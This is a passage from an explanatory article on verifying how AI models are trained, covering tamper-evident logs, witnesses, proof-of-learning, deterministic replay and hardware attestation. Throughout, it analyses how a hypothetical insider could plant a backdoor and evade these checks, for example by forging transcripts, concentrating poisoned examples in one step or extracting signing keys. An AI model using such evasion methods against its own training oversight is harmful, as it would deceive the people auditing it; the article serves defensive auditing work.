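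Browsers enforce logging by rejecting certificates that lack timestamps from enough logs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one, with at least two different companies running the logs. Mozilla applies similar numbers in Firefox. Authorities could still issue unlogged certificates, although these browsers rejected them. Since June 15, 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required authorities that Chrome trusts to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate itself.

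### Two histories

A reader can use the two proofs to check that an entry belongs under a certain root and that a newer root extends an older one, but cannot use them to check whether everyone else has the same root.

Suppose the training log has six entries and Moreau controls the server. Moreau creates what is called a split view by writing two versions of entry 7 and showing them to different people. The engineers see a version that records an extra fine-tuning run, because they need to load the resulting weights, and the auditor sees a version that records a routine test. Moreau then extends and signs both trees. Both are consistent with the first six entries and pass every later check, so the auditor never learns of the extra run.

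In 2014, Laurie argued that nobody needs to trust a log, because anyone can check it and prove any misbehavior. Seven years later, Laurie and colleagues wrote more cautiously that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms exist, because showing different readers inconsistent views of a log can defeat the checks.

Comparing roots exposes a split view. If the auditor and an engineer hold different signed roots for a log of eight entries, the two signatures prove that the keeper cheated. If their roots are for logs of different sizes, they can ask for a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce if the view is split. Laurie suggested that browsers could compare roots automatically by leaving a few signed roots with each website they visit and picking up others in return. He called this gossip, and exactly what to pass on was still an open question.

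Gossip detects a split view only after the fact, and only if readers who were shown different versions of the log compare them. Witnesses, independent parties that countersign each new root, work earlier because readers reject a root that has too few countersignatures. Sigsum, a log design with witnessing built in, describes it as a proactive form of gossip.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, from the cryptography project C2SP, sets out the procedure. For each log, the witness stores the size and root that it last countersigned. The keeper sends a new signed root with a consistency proof from the old one. The witness checks the keeper's signature, checks that the proof starts from the stored root, and verifies the proof. If the size has not changed, the root must not have changed either. The witness saves the new root and returns a timestamped countersignature only if all these checks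 pass. An honest witness that has countersigned a log with one version of entry 7 will therefore refuse to countersign a log with the other.

The number of countersignatures a root needs determines how many corrupt witnesses Moreau needs to get two conflicting histories signed. If there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures, the two histories need six, so at least one witness must sign both. One corrupt witness is enough if Moreau can get a different pair of honest witnesses to sign each history. If a root needs four signatures, Moreau needs at least three corrupt witnesses, although two broken servers would be enough to hold up the log. If a root needs only two, Moreau can get a different pair of honest witnesses to sign each history and needs no corrupt ones. This assumes that the engineers and the auditor rely on the same five witnesses.

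A keeper can also show the auditor an old but genuine root, such as last month's. A reader can reject a stale root by checking the time on each countersignature, but the protocol's list of unfinished work still includes a way for monitors to get fresh, well-witnessed roots.

### When the company keeps its own log

To keep a false web certificate hidden, an attacker has to control the certificate authority and every log whose timestamp the browser accepts. Several organizations run these, whereas a single AI company runs the training service, writes the entries and keeps the log.

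A witness in another department may be enough to guard against an engineer or a log administrator, provided the administrator has no access to the witness's machine. A senior executive could order both departments to cooperate, so guarding against one requires a witness outside the company.

A company can arrange this without giving up its secrets. Mih (2026), in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, an early draft submitted to the IETF, proposes a private log from which only signed roots leave the building. (The draft calls these roots checkpoints; they have nothing to do with saved weights.) The witness never receives an entry. The draft also sets rules for a company that wants outsiders to rely on its log:

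- It declares the longest interval it will leave between signed roots, so a missing one is itself a warning.
- It names its witnesses. One that the company runs itself counts only as a backup copy.
- It makes no claims about entries added since the last witnessed root.

The interval between published roots decides how long someone has to alter the log unnoticed. Suppose Moreau has access to the log and has stolen the training service's signing key. The run starts at 08:00 on March 4, and the service records the hash of the altered dataset. If the company sends out a signed root every hour, Moreau has until about 09:00 to replace that hash with 7c90, compared with sixteen hours if the company sends one only at midnight. A stolen key for signing roots would let Moreau forge future entries, but any root that contradicts one the witnesses already hold will fail their check.

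An auditor can also ask for a range of the log, such as entries 4,000 to 5,000, and confirm that the company has left none out. If the company has deleted the file behind an entry, its hash remains in the log, so the auditor can see that the file is missing.

Mih acknowledges that witnesses cannot tell whether an entry is true, so false entries would produce "a perfectly witnessed set of false records". Witnesses also cannot tell whether the company logged everything it did or whether it keeps a second log.

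The web is moving toward having certificate authorities keep the logs that are used to check them. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new kind of certificate that consists largely of an inclusion proof. Each authority keeps its own tree and signs one root for potentially millions of certificates. A certificate cannot exist outside the tree, because every certificate contains its inclusion proof. Google plans to start public use in early 2027 and to open the system to more authorities in the third quarter of that year.

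Because the authorities keep their own logs, outside copies matter more. Google Chrome's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* requires every authority in the test phase to run a mirror, which copies and countersigns other authorities' logs. Google expects to keep this arrangement at least at first. AI companies could likewise countersign one another's roots without seeing any entries, and a competitor has little reason to help hide a rewritten log.

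### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

A public, well-kept log is useless if no one reads it. The internet company Cloudflare uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates domain names into numerical addresses for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said its staff had entered the wrong address during internal tests.

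Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could find them. Cloudflare runs such logs and a monitor that warns customers about false certificates, but it still missed all twelve. Its monitor did not raise alerts for certificates that named a numerical address. Even if it had, Cloudflare's staff could not have kept up, because they had too many names and certificates to review by hand and the company had not built adequate filters. Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because they were so noisy.

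Outsiders found the certificates, and a post about them appeared on Hacker News on September 1, 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days and took up the matter only after Zhang (2025) sent *Incident Report* to a public mailing list on September 3. Three of the certificates were still valid that day. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

The harm was probably small. Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's software did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's did, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. But the detection, which Cloudflare called "a lucky one", also depended on Fina having logged the certificates. Most programs that use the 1.1.1.1 service do not require proof of logging, so an attacker could have skipped that step.

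Facebook's security team, while monitoring certificate logs, once spotted two certificates that broke the company's own policies and had both revoked within hours, before anyone had put them into production. But monitoring takes resources. According to agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again*, one monitoring company maintains a 51-terabyte database of every certificate log. Chrome's engineers have a program that checks the logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, and they aim to respond to problems within 24 hours, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025).

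### Where training differs from certificates

**Training entries are confidential.** Their lists of datasets, settings and graders are far more valuable to a competitor than the contents of a certificate. A certificate contains mostly information that its owner would show to every visitor, yet some companies objected to publishing even that. DigiCert, a certificate authority, let customers keep certificates with sensitive domain names out of the logs, but planned to end this option on June 1, 2026.

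Keeping the entries in-house and sending out only the roots solves most of this, but information can still leak in two ways. First, a signed root includes the number of entries, so a competitor who sees a sudden increase may infer that a large project has begun. Mih suggests padding the log with reserved entries. Second, inclusion proofs contain hashes of neighboring entries. In the tree above, an auditor who checks entry 6 receives H5 and could use it to confirm a guess at entry 5 if that entry is short and predictable. Adding a long random number to each entry, as in a commitment, prevents this. Who may open the entries themselves is a separate decision.

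No outsider owns an AI company's model the way a bank owns its website. The bank knows which certificates it ordered, can recognize a false one without technical skill, and has a strong reason to look. An AI company's customers don't know which fine-tuning runs the company approved, so they could read the whole log without recognizing an unapproved one.

The nearest equivalents work inside the company. Adeyemi would recognize an approval forged in Adeyemi's name, and a dataset's owner might question a run that used it. Nobody has a similar reason to notice an extra run with a plausible purpose. A program can do part of this checking by comparing every run with its approval and reporting any difference in the dataset, code, settings or parent weights. Cloudflare's experience suggests that it should report only the differences, because people would soon stop reading a daily list of every run.

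**One company writes every entry in its training log.** With certificates, hundreds of authorities submit entries, several organizations keep logs, and browser makers can stop trusting any authority or log. No outside program rejects a model whose training is missing from the company's log, and the weights work just as well without an inclusion proof. The company could make the servers that load its models refuse unlogged ones, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but it would also control those servers.

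**A false training entry looks like a true one.** This is the most fundamental difference between a training log and a certificate log, which contains the certificate itself, the object an attacker needs. Anyone who reads Fina's certificates can see that they name 1.1.1.1 and that Fina signed them, and Cloudflare knows that it never asked for them. A training entry only describes something that happened on other machines. If Moreau makes the service log the approved hash, no reader can tell from the log that the entry is false, however many witnesses have signed it.

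The comparison is more accurate for finished files, such as the served weights or the system prompt. These files still exist after their hashes are logged, so somebody with access can hash them again. Existing deployments mostly log hashes of such files.

### Logs of AI software and models

Laurie proposed in 2014 that software makers log the programs they distribute. A logged program can still be harmful, but logging makes it much harder to send one victim a special malicious version, because that version either appears in the public log or fails the check that it was logged.

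Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple applies this idea to the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple adds a fingerprint of each software version to an append-only public log. A phone sends data only to a server whose hardware provides evidence that it is running a version in the log. The developer Willison (2024) thought this was the most impressive part of the design, because outside experts can confirm that the software they inspected is the software Apple runs.

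Apple promises to publish the operating system, the applications and all relevant executable programs for inspection within 90 days of a version entering the log, or when relevant updates are available if that is sooner. A bad version could therefore serve users for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although Apple could not later deny having run it.

This protects users' data against Apple's own staff, among others. Apple also rules out special access for its engineers, even during a serious outage. These measures offer much less protection against changes to training. Rewriting the server program would leave a public entry, but an insider could poison a fine-tuning dataset without altering any program that Apple publishes.

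Logs also exist for model weights. Once a released model's hash is in Sigstore's public log, the developer cannot later replace the file and claim it never changed. The entry need not describe how the developer trained the model.

IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025) describes logs that accept a broader range of entries. They can hold any signed statement about a product in a supply chain. An AI company could use one for the twelve claims that Tan and colleagues list, if it were willing to share those claims with the log's operator. Otherwise it could keep a private log and register only the signed roots, as Mih intends. For a log of about a million entries, a signed root and its consistency proof take up roughly one kilobyte with an ordinary signature, so a company that reported every hour would send each witness only about 24 kilobytes a day.

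## Replaying parts of a run to check that the log is true

Witnesses can confirm that nobody has rewritten an entry, but they can't tell whether the training service loaded dataset 7c90. Somebody has to compare the entry with the training itself, which is possible because each training step is a calculation that anyone with the same inputs can repeat. For example, an auditor might repeat a step and find that a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 move a weight from 0.50 to 0.48. If the log records 0.46 as the new weight, the training program did something other than what the log describes.

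Repeating the entire run would expose such differences, but it would take as much compute as the original training, so practical methods repeat only a small part of the run.

### Saved checkpoints and repeated segments

The idea goes back to Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. An owner who had really trained a model could show how its weights developed, while a thief would have only the final file. They also wanted companies to be able to check training that they had outsourced. Their method, proof-of-learning, requires the trainer to keep a transcript:

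1. Start from random weights, or from a model that has a transcript of its own.
2. At every step, record which examples are in the batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings.
3. Every *k* steps, save the weights.
4. At the end, encrypt the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, then sign and publish it.

The verifier then does the following:

1. Check the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, run a statistical test on them. (In Jia and colleagues' smaller network, about seven training steps were enough to make the weights fail this test.)
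2. Measure how far the weights moved between each saved checkpoint and the next. For each pass through the data, select the few segments with the largest moves.
3. For each selected segment, load the first checkpoint, check the hashes of the examples, and repeat the *k* steps.
4. Accept the segment if the repeated weights W′ end up close enough to the logged weights W:

distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

The distance can be the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. The verifier needs the tolerance δ because graphics processors (GPUs) don't repeat a long calculation exactly.

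Jia and colleagues measured these differences on two image-recognition networks, each trained for 78,000 steps, using a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. Repeating single steps of the smaller network gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955, almost as large as if the models had been trained independently. So the verifier has to restart from a saved checkpoint every few hundred steps or fewer, and set the tolerance above the noise of one segment but well below 1.

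### How forged transcripts passed

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a transcript would take at least as much computing as training the model. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported forgeries that took less computing. Their forger, who has only the final model and the training data, makes up the intermediate checkpoints and then alters the examples slightly until a replay ends within the tolerance. This is easier if the checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.10 and checkpoints 0.05 apart, a replay passes even if the examples don't move the weights at all.

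Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included most of the people who had proposed the method, found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that these attacks depended on loose settings. Zhang and colleagues had let the forger use segments of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, although the verifier should choose both. When Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack stopped working.

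But Fang and colleagues also found forgeries that took less computation and worked under stricter settings, and traced them to two general weaknesses. The first is a fixed tolerance. GPU noise varies over the course of a run, so a tolerance wide enough for the noisiest steps is too wide for the others, where false steps can pass the check. The second is the rule for choosing segments. A forger who knows that the verifier will check the segments with the largest changes to the weights can make sure that those segments are genuine.

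One way to improve the tolerance is to tie it to the size of each update. If the replayed and logged updates must differ by less than the length of the shorter one, they have to point in roughly the same direction, and a replay that leaves the weights unchanged fails. Fang and colleagues report that this rule stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. They could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because nobody has a good enough mathematical description of the noise. The choice of segments is easier to fix, by drawing them at random after the trainer has committed to the transcript.

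These forgers have a finished model and want to fabricate a training history for it with little compute. Moreau, by contrast, has the company's GPUs and a real training run whose history includes 250 extra examples. Nearly everything in Moreau's transcript is true, so the verifier has to detect a small lie.

### Fixing the order before training starts

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the more closely related problem of how a regulator or auditor could check which data produced a model, even if the trainer were willing to use a lot of computing power to deceive them.

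Their main defense is to take the choice of data order away from the trainer. The trainer hashes every example and then hashes all the results together with a number *r*:

seed = hash(hash(example 1), hash(example 2), …, hash(example n), *r*)

A public program turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character of one example produces a different seed and an entirely different order. To design an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know what the weights will be when training reaches it, but finishing the example changes the order and therefore those weights. The trainer may choose *r*, a 32-bit number, to run several experiments on the same data. This leaves about four billion seeds to pick from, so the trainer still has to log every run.

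Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to check whether a model really trained on the examples in its log. Models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For any example, a verifier can calculate

memorization = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

In a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, this number was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then fell. The same pattern appeared in models of up to one billion weights. The peak is missing if the trainer skipped data it claims to have used, or made up a checkpoint by blending two real ones. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

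This works only for examples that the verifier has, so it can't reveal an undeclared one. To find additions, Choi and colleagues replayed segments in which the weights had changed by an unusually large amount. In one experiment, they mixed undeclared computer code into a single segment of 1,000 steps, so that it made up 5% of the data. The weights changed visibly more than in neighboring segments, and replaying the segment confirmed that the log was false.

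Moreau's 250 examples make up about 0.02% of the data, roughly 1/250 of that 5%. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect additions this small or inserted backdoors, and that it would also miss small edits made directly to the weights. An attacker might disguise a larger addition by briefly training at a lower learning rate than the log gives, or by leaving out some approved examples to make room. The fixed order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training and nobody can hash it beforehand.

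### Two datasets, one set of weights

Another problem with transcripts is that different batches can produce the same weights, which affects any claim that a company did *not* use certain data. Each training step updates the weights using the average gradient of a batch. Gradients of 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.2, and so do two gradients of 0.2. Either pair of examples moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.48, so nobody can tell from the new weight which pair the trainer used.

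A forger only needs a different batch to produce weights that match within the tolerance. An exact match would be rare in a real model, which has billions of weights. Choi and colleagues cite 2022 research in which forged transcripts for small neural networks supported false claims about the training data.

Suppose a company says that it never trained on a customer's emails. Neither the final weights nor a transcript that could have been written afterwards can prove this, because the company could have trained on the emails and then searched for other examples that lead to nearly the same checkpoints. The transcript is much stronger evidence if the company committed to the dataset and its order before the run, and if replays have to match exactly. Choi and colleagues' seed rules out the forgeries from 2022, because swapping in another dataset would change the order of all the training data.

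Even a true, exact transcript covers only one run. If the company started from an older model, that model may have been trained on the emails, which is why Jia and colleagues ask for a chain of transcripts back to random weights. A search by hash also finds only exact copies of the emails, so it would miss a summary of them. Masud and Shefa's panda experiment showed that a model can even pick up a trait from lists of numbers that never mention it.

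### Making two runs agree exactly

The tolerance is the weakest part of all these schemes, so it matters whether a company can do without one. The noise comes from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and may combine their results in whatever order they finish. Two runs of the same step can therefore differ in the last digit, and every later step builds on the difference.

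The fix is to force the additions into a fixed order, but this worked poorly in 2021. Jia and colleagues turned on the deterministic settings in their training software, which reduced the error of a full repeat from 0.955 to 0.569 for the smaller network but didn't help the larger one. The settings also slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

Five years later, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report exact repeats with much less overhead in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They need exact repeats for a design that would prove a training run correct without revealing it. They fix the order of additions in each routine where it can vary: matrix multiplication, the attention mechanism (which relates the words in a text to one another), and the exchange of results between GPUs. On a Llama model with 7 billion weights,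 trained on eight H100 GPUs, this added between 1.6% and 8.2% overhead. They estimate that the same overhead would cost between $1.6 million and $8.2 million on a $100 million training run.

Deterministic mode slows some setups more. Most of the extra time goes into the backward pass of the attention mechanism, which calculates its gradients. This pass runs 23% to 82% slower in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. Very large models also need groups of GPUs to share individual matrix calculations. The available deterministic settings for that exchange reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a new routine for it. Repeating a run exactly also requires the same type of chip, because different types add and round differently.

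Exact repetition lets the verifier set the tolerance to zero. Changing a single example in a batch of 128 will almost certainly alter at least one digit in the weights, so the hash will no longer match. Exact repetition also lets a company keep full checkpoints only at intervals, because an investigator can rebuild the weights in between.

A mismatch still doesn't prove tampering, because GPUs occasionally make errors without reporting them. This happens about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation, according to the studies that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. A pre-training run of 10 million GPU-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 such errors, and an attacker could try to pass off a false step as one of them. A fine-tuning job that takes 1,000 GPU-hours has at most about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one, so an investigator should take a mismatch there seriously.

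Replaying part of a run also requires the right hardware. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that users of today's largest models can't check how the weights were produced, even if the developer publishes all the data and code. They also judge that proof-of-learning isn't robust enough, and that methods based on exactly repeatable training have worked for models of about one billion weights but still demand too much of the verifier. An auditor inside an AI company is better placed because the company already has the right GPUs, but an auditor who uses the company's cluster also has to trust whoever runs it.

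### A record of every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most complete system so far, built so that researchers could prove how they had trained the models in their papers. A "witness" here is the record itself, not a party that countersigns a log. The system documents every training step and replays about 1% of the steps during training.

Checking a step takes much less computation right after it happens than later. To replay step 7,300 later, an auditor needs the weights as they stood just before it. If the company saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the auditor has to start from step 7,000. Checking 100 random steps of a 10,000-step run this way would mean repeating about nine-tenths of the run. Liu and Sharma's program avoids this by checking a step right after it happens, when the computer can still restore the old weights by subtracting the latest update.

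For each step, the program does the following:

1. Before the step, it records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's running averages, and hashes of the batch.
2. After the step, it records the new summary of the weights and the new hash of the running averages.
3. It calculates a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these records and a secret. If the number is 0.01 or less, the program will replay the step.
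4. In a replay, it restores the earlier state, runs the declared training code on the declared batch, and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and links it to the previous one.

The draw that selects which steps to replay depends on the finished record, so the trainer can't find out which steps will escape replay and cheat only on those. Each signing key works for one record, and the program derives the next key from it with a one-way calculation. Someone who steals a key could therefore sign later records but couldn't replace earlier ones.

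The summary of the weights, called a sketch, is what makes it affordable to cover every step. Hashing all the weights each time would be slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a smaller, fixed matrix of random numbers. Take a row of three weights, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the fixed numbers 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The sketch of the row is

0.3 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.9

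Changing any one weight changes this sum. To keep it at 0.9, an attacker has to change at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by adding 0.1 to the first and subtracting 0.1 from the second. If the sketch keeps *l* numbers per row, an attacker has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in the row to go unnoticed. An edit to that many weights can still go unnoticed if it leaves all *l* numbers unchanged.

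The program hashes each batch in two ways. An ordinary hash ties the batch to the record. A rolling hash covers every stretch of, say, 50 tokens, so that someone can later check whether training included a particular passage. Rolling hashes are quick to compute because neighboring stretches overlap, so the program can work out each hash from the previous one. If the tokens are 4, 1, 7 and 2, and the program treats each group of three as a number, the first group gives 417. To get the second, it drops the 4, shifts the remaining digits one place left and adds the 2, which gives 172. The real version uses much larger numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

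Someone could also hide data in the training code, for example by writing 250 examples into the program instead of putting them in a batch. Liu and Sharma's system therefore extracts the compiled training step, measures its size, signs it, and uses that same version for every replay.

Afterwards, a verifier goes through the chain once, checking the signatures, the random draws and the results of the replays. It also checks that each step starts from the state where the previous one ended, and that the final model's sketch appears in the chain. This runs on a single processor core and needs no GPU.

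Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. At the largest size, on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is moderate for a research project but high for a company that spends $100 million on a run. Nobody has tried the system on thousands of GPUs, where the overhead could be lower or higher. Much of it comes from copying the optimizer's running averages out of the GPU, which adds the least time when the GPUs are already waiting for one another.

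The detection tests involved replacing, adding or removing training sequences, with the changes spread evenly over the run. With 1% of steps replayed, the system caught replacements almost every time in amounts that had been enough to poison a model in earlier experiments. It also caught undeclared additions, which Choi and colleagues' memorization test can't reliably detect.

They then attacked the sketch. Starting from an honestly trained model with 100 million weights, they tried to change its behavior on a chosen set of texts without changing its other behavior or its sketch. Every altered model they report had a measurably different sketch, and the more they tried to keep the sketch the same, the less they could change the behavior without damaging the model. In a separate test, the sketch did not detect some small edits, but these hardly affected the model's output.

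Their mathematical proof guarantees less than these experiments suggest. If an attacker found an edit that the sketch misses and kept the optimizer's running averages correct, only the replay's check of one randomly chosen weight could expose it. If the edit changed 1,000 weights out of a billion, replaying that step would have a one-in-a-million chance of catching it. Undeclared examples are easier to catch because they normally disturb the running averages, which the replay compares in full.

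### The odds of catching 250 examples

How well random replay works depends mostly on how many steps are false. If the program replays each step with probability *p*, a single false step escapes with probability 1 − *p*. If *k* steps are false and the draws are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This assumes that a replay always recognizes a false step, which is reasonable if repeats are exact.

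In the invented run, the 250 examples are spread over about 250 of the 10,000 steps. With *p* = 1%, the chance of catching Moreau is 1 − 0.99^250, or 92%. But Moreau controls the order in which the altered program reads the data. If Moreau enlarges one batch and packs all 250 examples into it, only one step is false and the chance falls to 1%. (Without enlarging any batch, the examples would fill two steps, for a chance of 2%.)

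| Share of steps replayed | 1 false step | 25 false steps | 250 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 100 steps) | 1% | 22% | 92% |
| 5% (about 500 steps) | 5% | 72% | more than 99.9% |
| 20% (about 2,000 steps) | 20% | 99.6% | more than 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and Sharma's measured detection rates closely match this kind of calculation, but they tested evenly spread changes, which are easier to detect. An insider who knows about the replays would concentrate the changes in a small part of the run.

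The surest way to raise the 1% is to replay the whole run. This is infeasible for pre-training but realistic for many fine-tuning runs, which are also where an insider is most likely to interfere. If the Instella model's 2.9 million fine-tuning examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total only 0.04% of its pre-training data. A company could replay all of a stage that size at little extra cost and use random sampling only for the long runs.

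A verifier can also look for steps with unusually large updates. Common optimizers limit how far each weight moves in one step, which limits how much that step can teach a model. To plant a backdoor in a single step, Moreau might have to raise the learning rate for that step, and the weights would then move unusually far. Logging the length of every update takes a few bytes per step, and a program could automatically replay the steps with the longest updates. It would still have to replay randomly drawn steps as well, because Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can exploit a verifier known to check only the largest updates. Experiments would be needed to find out how well a backdoor survives when somebody packs it into one ordinary-sized step, and the results would matter a lot for how worried to be about that 1%.

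Further audits help only modestly. If a company keeps enough checkpoints for a new sample of 1% of the steps to be checked every month, ten months of audits raise the chance of finding a single false step to just under 10%.

An attacker could abandon every run in which a replay hits a false step and start over until one gets through. Liu and Sharma guard against this by counting an abandoned run as a failed one. They add that if 1% of steps are replayed, an attacker would need about 100 full training runs to escape detection, but the formula gives fewer. A run with 250 false steps escapes 8% of the time, so an attacker needs about twelve attempts on average. With one false step, the first attempt usually succeeds. An attacker can afford twelve attempts at a short fine-tuning job, so the rule about abandoned runs matters more than the cost of repeating them. The rule works only if every start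 goes into a log that the attacker doesn't control.

### The program that everyone has to trust

Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer may be dishonest and controls the training code, data, memory and storage. Yet their recording program runs on the trainer's machine. If Moreau could alter the program, it would sign whatever Moreau wanted, including replays that never took place.

Liu and Sharma therefore put the signing keys into a small component whose code they scramble, a technique called white-box cryptography. The component also measures the rest of the recording software, so that changes to that software show up in the record. The scheme depends on the assumption that the trainer can't forge this component's behavior, copy its code for use elsewhere, or modify it without leaving a trace. Part of the checking also has to run inside the same Python process as the trainer's code. They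 block the obvious ways of interfering with it but describe this protection as a best effort.

Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which would prove that the checking program ran correctly. For the working version they chose scrambled code, which is weaker but faster. They gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and told it to produce a false record that would pass, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. They call this minimal red-teaming and don't claim that the component is fully secure.

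An insider has much longer than eight hours. An administrator at an AI company could take a copy of the component home, study it for months, and try again after every update. Anyone who extracted the keys could sign a flawless record of 10,000 steps on the approved data without running any of them.

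## Having the hardware vouch for the run

Liu and Sharma hid their signing keys in scrambled code because an administrator can read and change nearly everything on an ordinary machine. Many server processors can hide keys more securely in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the processor isolates from all other software, including the software that manages the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets unreadable data. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded there.

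Early versions protected one program at a time, in what Intel calls an enclave. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Ordinary training software can run inside these confidential virtual machines with few changes. Cloud companies offer them to customers who want to keep their data private from the cloud's own staff, but for a training record, the signed statement matters more than the privacy.

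### From launch to signature

Remote attestation is the procedure by which somebody elsewhere checks that statement. On an Intel server with TDX, it works as follows:

1. The hypervisor, the program that manages the server's virtual machines, loads an image containing an operating system, software libraries and the training program.
2. Intel's TDX module, a separate program that the hypervisor cannot alter, hashes the image as it loads. The result is the launch measurement.
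3. While the virtual machine runs, it can give the module other data to include, such as the hash of a file.
4. The processor combines the launch measurement, a measurement of the TDX module and the added data into a report. It seals the report with a secret key that software cannot read.
5. Another Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the seal and signs the report with a key that traces back to Intel through certificates. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
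6. The verifier checks the signature and compares each measurement with the value it should have.

The verifier also needs to know that the quote is new, or Moreau could send one from an earlier, honest run. To check this, the verifier usually sends a random number and looks for it in the quote.

In the invented run, the auditor would calculate the expected launch measurement from the approved machine image. If Moreau adds one line to the training program in that image, the measurement changes and the check fails.

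But the launch measurement doesn't cover the training data. Suppose the approved program opens a file called "invoices-3". Moreau can replace that file on the disk without changing the program. The same image then starts, gets the same measurement and a valid quote, and trains on the 250 extra examples.

The program has to hash the same copy of each example that it trains on. If it hashes the file when the run starts and reads it from the disk again later, Moreau can present the approved file for hashing and swap it afterwards, because the disk lies outside the protected memory.

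### Measuring data in random order

Laminator, an earlier system, trained small classifiers inside an Intel enclave and put hashes of the data, settings and finished model into the quote, but it could not use GPUs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with its own confidential mode. The GPU and the virtual machine agree on keys and encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also supplies a signed report on its firmware and configuration, which becomes part of the evidence. A GPU without a confidential mode can't supply this report, so the verifier would notice if someone swapped one in.

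If the dataset fits in protected memory, the program loads it, hashes it once and trains on that copy. If the examples in the invented run average 1,000 tokens, the dataset takes up about 5 gigabytes, which would fit in the 128 gigabytes that Chantasantitam and colleagues gave their virtual machine. The auditor could then compare the hash in the quote directly with 7c90.

Larger datasets have to stay on disk, and training programs usually fetch their examples in random order. Hashing the examples one after another would give a different result for every shuffle, so the verifier would have no fixed value to compare it with. Chantasantitam and colleagues use a multiset hash, which comes out the same in any order. It turns each example into a number, multiplies the numbers together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime *q*:

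dataset hash = h(example 1) × h(example 2) × … × h(example *n*) mod *q*

If *q* is 7 and three examples give the numbers 3, 4 and 5, their product is 60 and the remainder is 4, in any order. Adding a fourth example with the number 2 makes the product 120 and the remainder 1. With the real prime, which has about 617 digits, finding a different dataset with the same remainder is impractical.

Because multiplication gives the same product in any order, a dishonest host could reorder the training data without changing the result. When the program requests example 12, for instance, the host could send example 900 and send example 12 later. To prevent this, the program hashes each example together with its position in the dataset, so a swap changes the product. The hash still doesn't record the order in which an honest program read the data. A company can log that order by including the random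 seed in the attested settings.

The method also requires the program to read every example exactly once. For jobs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which needs a separate proof for each example. To connect the multiset hash to an approval that contains an ordinary hash, they use a separate attested job that reads the dataset and reports both hashes.

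### Fine-tuning and quantization

For a fine-tuning run, the quote covers hashes of the starting weights, the tokenizer, the settings, the dataset and the new weights. For quantization, it covers the original model, the method and the compressed copy. A reader can link these quotes because the output of one job is the input of the next. In the invented entry, the quotes would link the parent weights a41f to the new weights 1e5b, and those to the 8-bit copy d26c. If someone altered a file between two jobs, its hashes in the two quotes would not match.

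The measured costs were mostly small:

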